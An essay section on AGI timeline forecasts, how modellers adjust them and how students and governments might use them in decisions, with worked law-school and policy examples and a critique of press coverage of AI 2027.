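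Forecasts depend on who is asked as well as on how the question is worded. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for a milestone at least as demanding as the panel's. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its own newsletter and social media, where people who expect fast progress are common. AI Digest describes the survey's milestone as covering every cognitive task, while Epoch AI describes it as covering every task, apparently including physical ones.

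*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that a panel's median can also shift because different people answer. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem on one question by comparing answers from the same 264 people nine months apart. They forecast where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of past technologies. The experts' average rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' average, which had started lower, rose by 0.4, narrowing the gap between them.

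The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, pick each of three scenarios for AI progress by then (slow, moderate or rapid). The institute reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that the average expert gave it. But someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario would answer 23% while giving almost no chance to rapid progress being the majority view. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed this out, and also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

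### Why modellers adjust their own results

Modellers trust their judgement over their models despite this record. In April 2025, for example, Lifland's preferred method gave a median of December 2028, but he moved it to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model and obstacles it left out.

One way to make such an adjustment is to average the model's probability with the probability the forecaster would give if the model were useless. If w is the weight on the model, then

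final probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × fallback probability

The time-horizon method originally gave about a 55% chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027. A forecaster who put 70% weight on that estimate and the rest on a fallback estimate of 10% would have forecast 41.5%. When later corrections cut the model's estimate to 30%, that forecast would have fallen to 24%, a drop of 17.5 points instead of 25. Weighting the model's estimate this way limits the effect of an error that nobody has found yet.

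Lifland's adjustment soon looked wise, because the May 2025 revision of the model by Lifland and Jurkovic brought the median from his preferred method into line with his adjusted forecast.

His next adjustment, in December 2025, moved the new model's forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032 and has done less well. By November 2026 he expected a more demanding milestone to be reached in 2027. If he is right, the unadjusted forecast was closer.

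An undiscovered mistake in a model can make its forecast date too late as well as too early, so it justifies widening the range in both directions, as Kokotajlo did that December. Moving the median later requires a further reason. One is that obstacles the model leaves out, such as a shortage of training data, can only cause delay. Another is that a forecaster who loses faith in a model may fall back on the usual expectation that enormous changes don't happen within a few years. That expectation led the superforecasters of 2022 to predict AI test scores badly, and a modeller who relies on it risks repeating their error.

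## What can the forecasts tell someone who has to make a decision?

By June 2025 some people had made life decisions based on AI 2027, and titotal objected to this more than to anything else about the forecast. titotal thinks a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on its predictions, and found that the AI 2027 timelines model had neither. titotal considers rough models fine as an intellectual exercise, but thinks people should make plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and avoid actions that would be disastrous if their predictions were wrong. titotal declined to offer another forecast, because precise yearly predictions would only make people overconfident.

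AI Futures Project replied that nobody can avoid making an estimate. Its example is a student deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. The student is in effect assuming that AGI is far away if they ignore it as too speculative, or that it could be close if they avoid every costly commitment because the future is uncertain. The group would rather state the assumption as a number, and thinks that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. It compares AI 2027 to military war games about Taiwan, which can leave the players better prepared for a war even though they can't predict one.

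The group is right that there is no neutral default, but a flawed model improves on judgement only if people give it about the right weight. For example, a reader who guessed a 25% chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027, then adopted the time-horizon method's original 55%, would have ended up further from the corrected figure of 30%.

titotal's advice also needs a number before anyone can follow it. As Lifland points out, "extreme uncertainty" could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 0.3% chance of its arriving during a three-year degree. It could also mean giving some weight to AI company executives who expect it soon. Someone who gives 20% weight to people who think the chance is 50%, and otherwise expects nothing, arrives at 10%.

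The two sides' practical advice is more similar than it sounds. AI Futures Project also recommends robust plans, as long as they can cope with AGI arriving soon. titotal worries about people overreacting, but carrying on as before is risky too. How easily someone can reverse a decision may matter more than how good the model is. Taking a year's leave to work on AI safety is usually reversible, unlike spending one's retirement savings.

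### Whether to start law school

Lifland imagines a student who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive while they are in law school. They would regret going if it did but be glad they went if it came later, so they decide to go. Whether this reasoning works depends on how much the degree costs and how quickly it pays off.

Suppose the law degree costs $300,000 in fees and lost pay. Anna and Ben would both start in autumn 2027, graduate in summer 2030 and work for 35 years. As a lawyer, Anna would earn $40,000 a year more than in her current career. Ben already has a good job and would earn only $15,000 a year more. Both lose this advantage when AI makes legal training worthless. Ignoring interest, Anna needs seven and a half years of work to recover her costs and Ben needs 20. AGI in 2033 would leave both worse off for having gone to law school, so Lifland's student is too optimistic,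 at least about money.

The table shows their average gain or loss under three invented forecasts of when the advantage ends.

| Forecast | By summer 2030 | In summer 2040 | Not during their careers | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 30% | 20% | +$100,000 | −$150,000 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 40% | +$380,000 | −$45,000 |
| Late | 10% | 20% | 70% | +$760,000 | +$97,500 |

Anna should go under all three forecasts, so she can ignore the dispute between them. Ben should go only under the late one. If AI makes the degree worthless either by graduation or not at all, the rule is to go if

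probability of AI by graduation < 1 − (cost of degree ÷ extra earnings over a full career)

The limit is 79% for Anna and 43% for Ben. A revision from 55% to 30%, like the one to the AI 2027 model, would change Ben's decision but not Anna's.

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues could lead even Anna to decide against law school, because a 35% to 65% chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028 implies a higher chance by summer 2030. But such an AI would not end lawyers' careers immediately, since courts and licensing rules could protect their pay for years. A student who finds Naam's evidence from real work more persuasive would probably choose a forecast close to the late one.

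The decision also depends on ordinary financial assumptions, such as the interest rate. At 5% a year, Anna should stay away under the early forecast, and Ben should stay away even if AI never affects lawyers.

Waiting is a third option. Suppose the early and late forecasts are equally likely to be right, and waiting a year would show which one is. Better forecasts are valuable to Ben because they could change his mind. If he has to decide now, he stays out. If he waits, he goes only if the late forecast proves right, and he gains about $41,000 on average. Anna would go whichever forecast is right, so she would gain nothing by waiting and could lose up to $40,000 in earnings.

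A year may not resolve much of the uncertainty, though. AI Futures Project has published a history of its forecasters' median dates for AGI. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 by mid-2024, then to 2031 in April 2025 and back to 2035 that November. The forecasts will probably change before a long commitment ends, which is a reason to prefer commitments that can be ended early.

The near-term models help with only part of the student's question. They estimate when AI will automate coding and AI research, but Anna and Ben need to know about legal work in the 2030s and 2040s.

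### When no plan suits every date

Sometimes no plan works well in every scenario. Suppose someone who wants to influence AI policy can take a job with a legislator now or do a doctorate first. On an invented scale, the job is worth 10 points if AGI arrives within three years and 2 if it arrives later. The doctorate is worth 0 in the first case and 8 in the second. Doing some of each is worth 3 either way.

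Whatever the chance of AGI within three years, either the job or the doctorate is worth more on average than the mixture, though a planner who looks only at the worst outcome would choose the mixture. The job is better if that chance is above 37.5%, and the doctorate is better if it is below. A rough estimate is therefore enough unless it falls close to the threshold. For example, lowering a forecast from 60% to 45% wouldn't change the choice, but lowering it to 10% would.

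Zvi's advice is close to titotal's, even though Zvi takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. By this standard, the person who takes the legislator's job should keep the doctorate open.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that people already know enough about timelines. They would want a pause whether AGI was due in 2027 or 2035, so a new forecast would not change their position. They also see people abandon good projects that would pay off in 2029 to look for worse ones that would finish before the median forecast date for AGI. This is a mistake because, if the median is the end of 2028, there is a 50% chance that the project will have longer than that, and it may do some good before it is complete.

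But the argument works only for people who are already convinced. Many officials aren't, and numerical forecasts have helped to get their attention. The timing of a pause also matters, because a pause that starts years before it is needed delays useful AI and may be hard to sustain.

### Probabilities as a basis for public policy

A government needs better reasons than a student does, because it makes decisions for people who disagree with it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are criticizing estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which some people have used to argue for restricting AI development.

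Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use records of similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physical theory, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third way is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. An estimate near the top of the experts' range was at least 100 times as high as one near the bottom of the superforecasters' range.

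A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are accurate, because ordinary scoring barely detects exaggerated ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, you would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

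Narayanan and Kapoor exempt forecasts of AI milestones from this criticism, since forecasters can build a track record on them, and they don't object to companies or individuals using forecasts privately. But a milestone that is easy to check may not matter much. When they wrote in 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they considered weak evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

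Timeline models partly meet these standards. The growth of time horizons is a measured trend, though the record is short, while the horizon needed to replace an engineer is a personal judgement. A legislator could reasonably cite the trend in public, but would struggle to justify a costly law with a date that depends on Lifland's or Kokotajlo's threshold.

A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also work if it is high. This is a fair challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a political principle rather than a finding about AI.

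### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest in their RAND review that governments stop asking when AGI will arrive and prepare for several possible futures, including some in which it arrives early, as defence planners do for other threats. Language models drafted most of the review, so its appeals to experience deserve less weight than its reasoning. Its central argument is still sound, and a forecast can show planners a situation they have no plan for.

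The review recommends basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI can do in tests, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Support for research should continue regardless of timelines, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Governments can wait for visible job losses before helping workers, but they need to build the benefit and retraining systems years in advance.

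Governments should also decide beforehand what evidence would make them rethink. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing several-week software projects without human help, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

Both triggers need more precise definitions. If "several weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, public AI systems would reach the first trigger around May 2027 at a 50% success rate, or between about December 2027 and May 2028 at 80%. The second trigger is even harder to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies roughly 99% in Kwa's model, so an official relying on it could conclude that the company passed 50% long ago. The same official could conclude from staff accounts that the company is still far below 50%.

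AI companies have similar triggers in their own safety policies. Zvi quotes Cotra's view that, based on METR's November report, Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. The report's redactions make this hard for outsiders to check.

Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. They prefer to use indicators to structure regular reviews. This avoids overreacting to a flawed test, but it also lets officials explain away each new result, which is the problem triggers are meant to solve. A reasonable compromise is to commit in advance to a small first step, such as an independent investigation within a month, and leave larger decisions until afterwards.

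They also think it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. The difference doesn't affect whether to prepare at all, but it does matter for a retraining system that takes three years to set up. They concede that if the shortest timelines are right, most of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

### How forecasts mislead

Expressing a guess as a number can make it look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking probabilities, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. This bewildered experts, many of whom would consider 15% alarming.

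A vivid story causes a different problem, because readers remember its dates and forget the probabilities around them. AI 2027 depicts what seemed most likely only for the big questions, such as timing and government involvement, as Lifland explained on AXRP. A planner can use the broad course of the story to look for gaps in a plan, but shouldn't prepare only for the story's details.

Readers can mistake the story's date for the forecast, as press coverage did in January 2026. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its timeline by about three years and now predicted superintelligence in 2034. The article also quoted Kokotajlo explaining that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published the story.

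The Independent and other outlets had confused the most likely year with the new model's middle-value run. AI Futures Project pointed out that they had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's inputs by default. Kokotajlo's actual median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The reported change of "about three years" was therefore roughly right, but only by luck, and readers came away with the wrong starting date.

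AI Futures Project wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied any mistake. The group added a paragraph about its uncertainty to AI 2027 and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. The new default should prevent the mix-up over names, but visitors still see one person's dates first. Showing a range first, or both forecasters' dates side by side, would probably help more.

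By April, AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier again, and it did so twice more by November. A manager who shelved an emergency plan in January because of the headlines about a "delay" would have wanted to reinstate it within three months.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Sarma and colleagues write that chip companies began to use it as a shared schedule because each expected to lose to its rivals if it fell behind. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An AI company that believes a rival will automate research in 2027 has a similar reason to hurry. Forecasts of slow progress can have the opposite effect by discouraging investment.

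Anna's decision about law school has no effect on when AGI arrives, so she can take the forecast as given. A government or a leading AI company can't, because its own actions affect the outcome. It needs to know what would happen under each policy it is considering. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that this is much harder for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody does anything, but there is no such baseline for AI, because it doesn't exist without people, and companies already make it more controllable because customers want products that do what they're asked.

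### Which decisions need a date

Whether a decision needs a precise forecast depends mostly on how much the precaution costs compared with the harm it would prevent. If C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent if AI progress is fast, the precaution is worthwhile on average when

probability of fast progress > C ÷ L

Suppose an emergency plan costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage if a disaster happened. The plan is worth having if the probability of the disaster is above 1%, so someone who puts it at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% should both want the plan. If a year-long halt to AI training would cost $400 billion and prevent $1 trillion in damage from the same disaster, the threshold is 40%, and those two people should disagree about the halt.

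The rule breaks down if L has no limit, because the threshold falls to zero and any precaution seems justified, however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment justifies believing in God. Precautions also have drawbacks that are hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and research that nobody starts.

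| Decision | What a forecast needs to provide |
|---|---|
| Writing an emergency plan | A list of plausible paths |
| Securing AI systems against theft | A plausible path in which theft does serious harm |
| Building a team to test new AI systems | An early but plausible date, to decide when to start |
| Starting a degree that pays off quickly | Usually nothing, unless AI is very likely to arrive soon |
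| Starting a degree that pays off slowly | Probabilities for each of the next 20 years or so |
| Halting AI training | The risk at different dates, with and without the halt |

When preparation takes a long time, the median is usually the wrong date to use. Suppose a government needs two years to build a testing team and wants a 90% chance of having it ready before the Superhuman Coder arrives. It should start two years before the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival. In Lifland's forecast of April 2025, that date was 2026, so the government should have started in 2024, before he published it. If it had planned around the median of 2030, it would have started in 2028.
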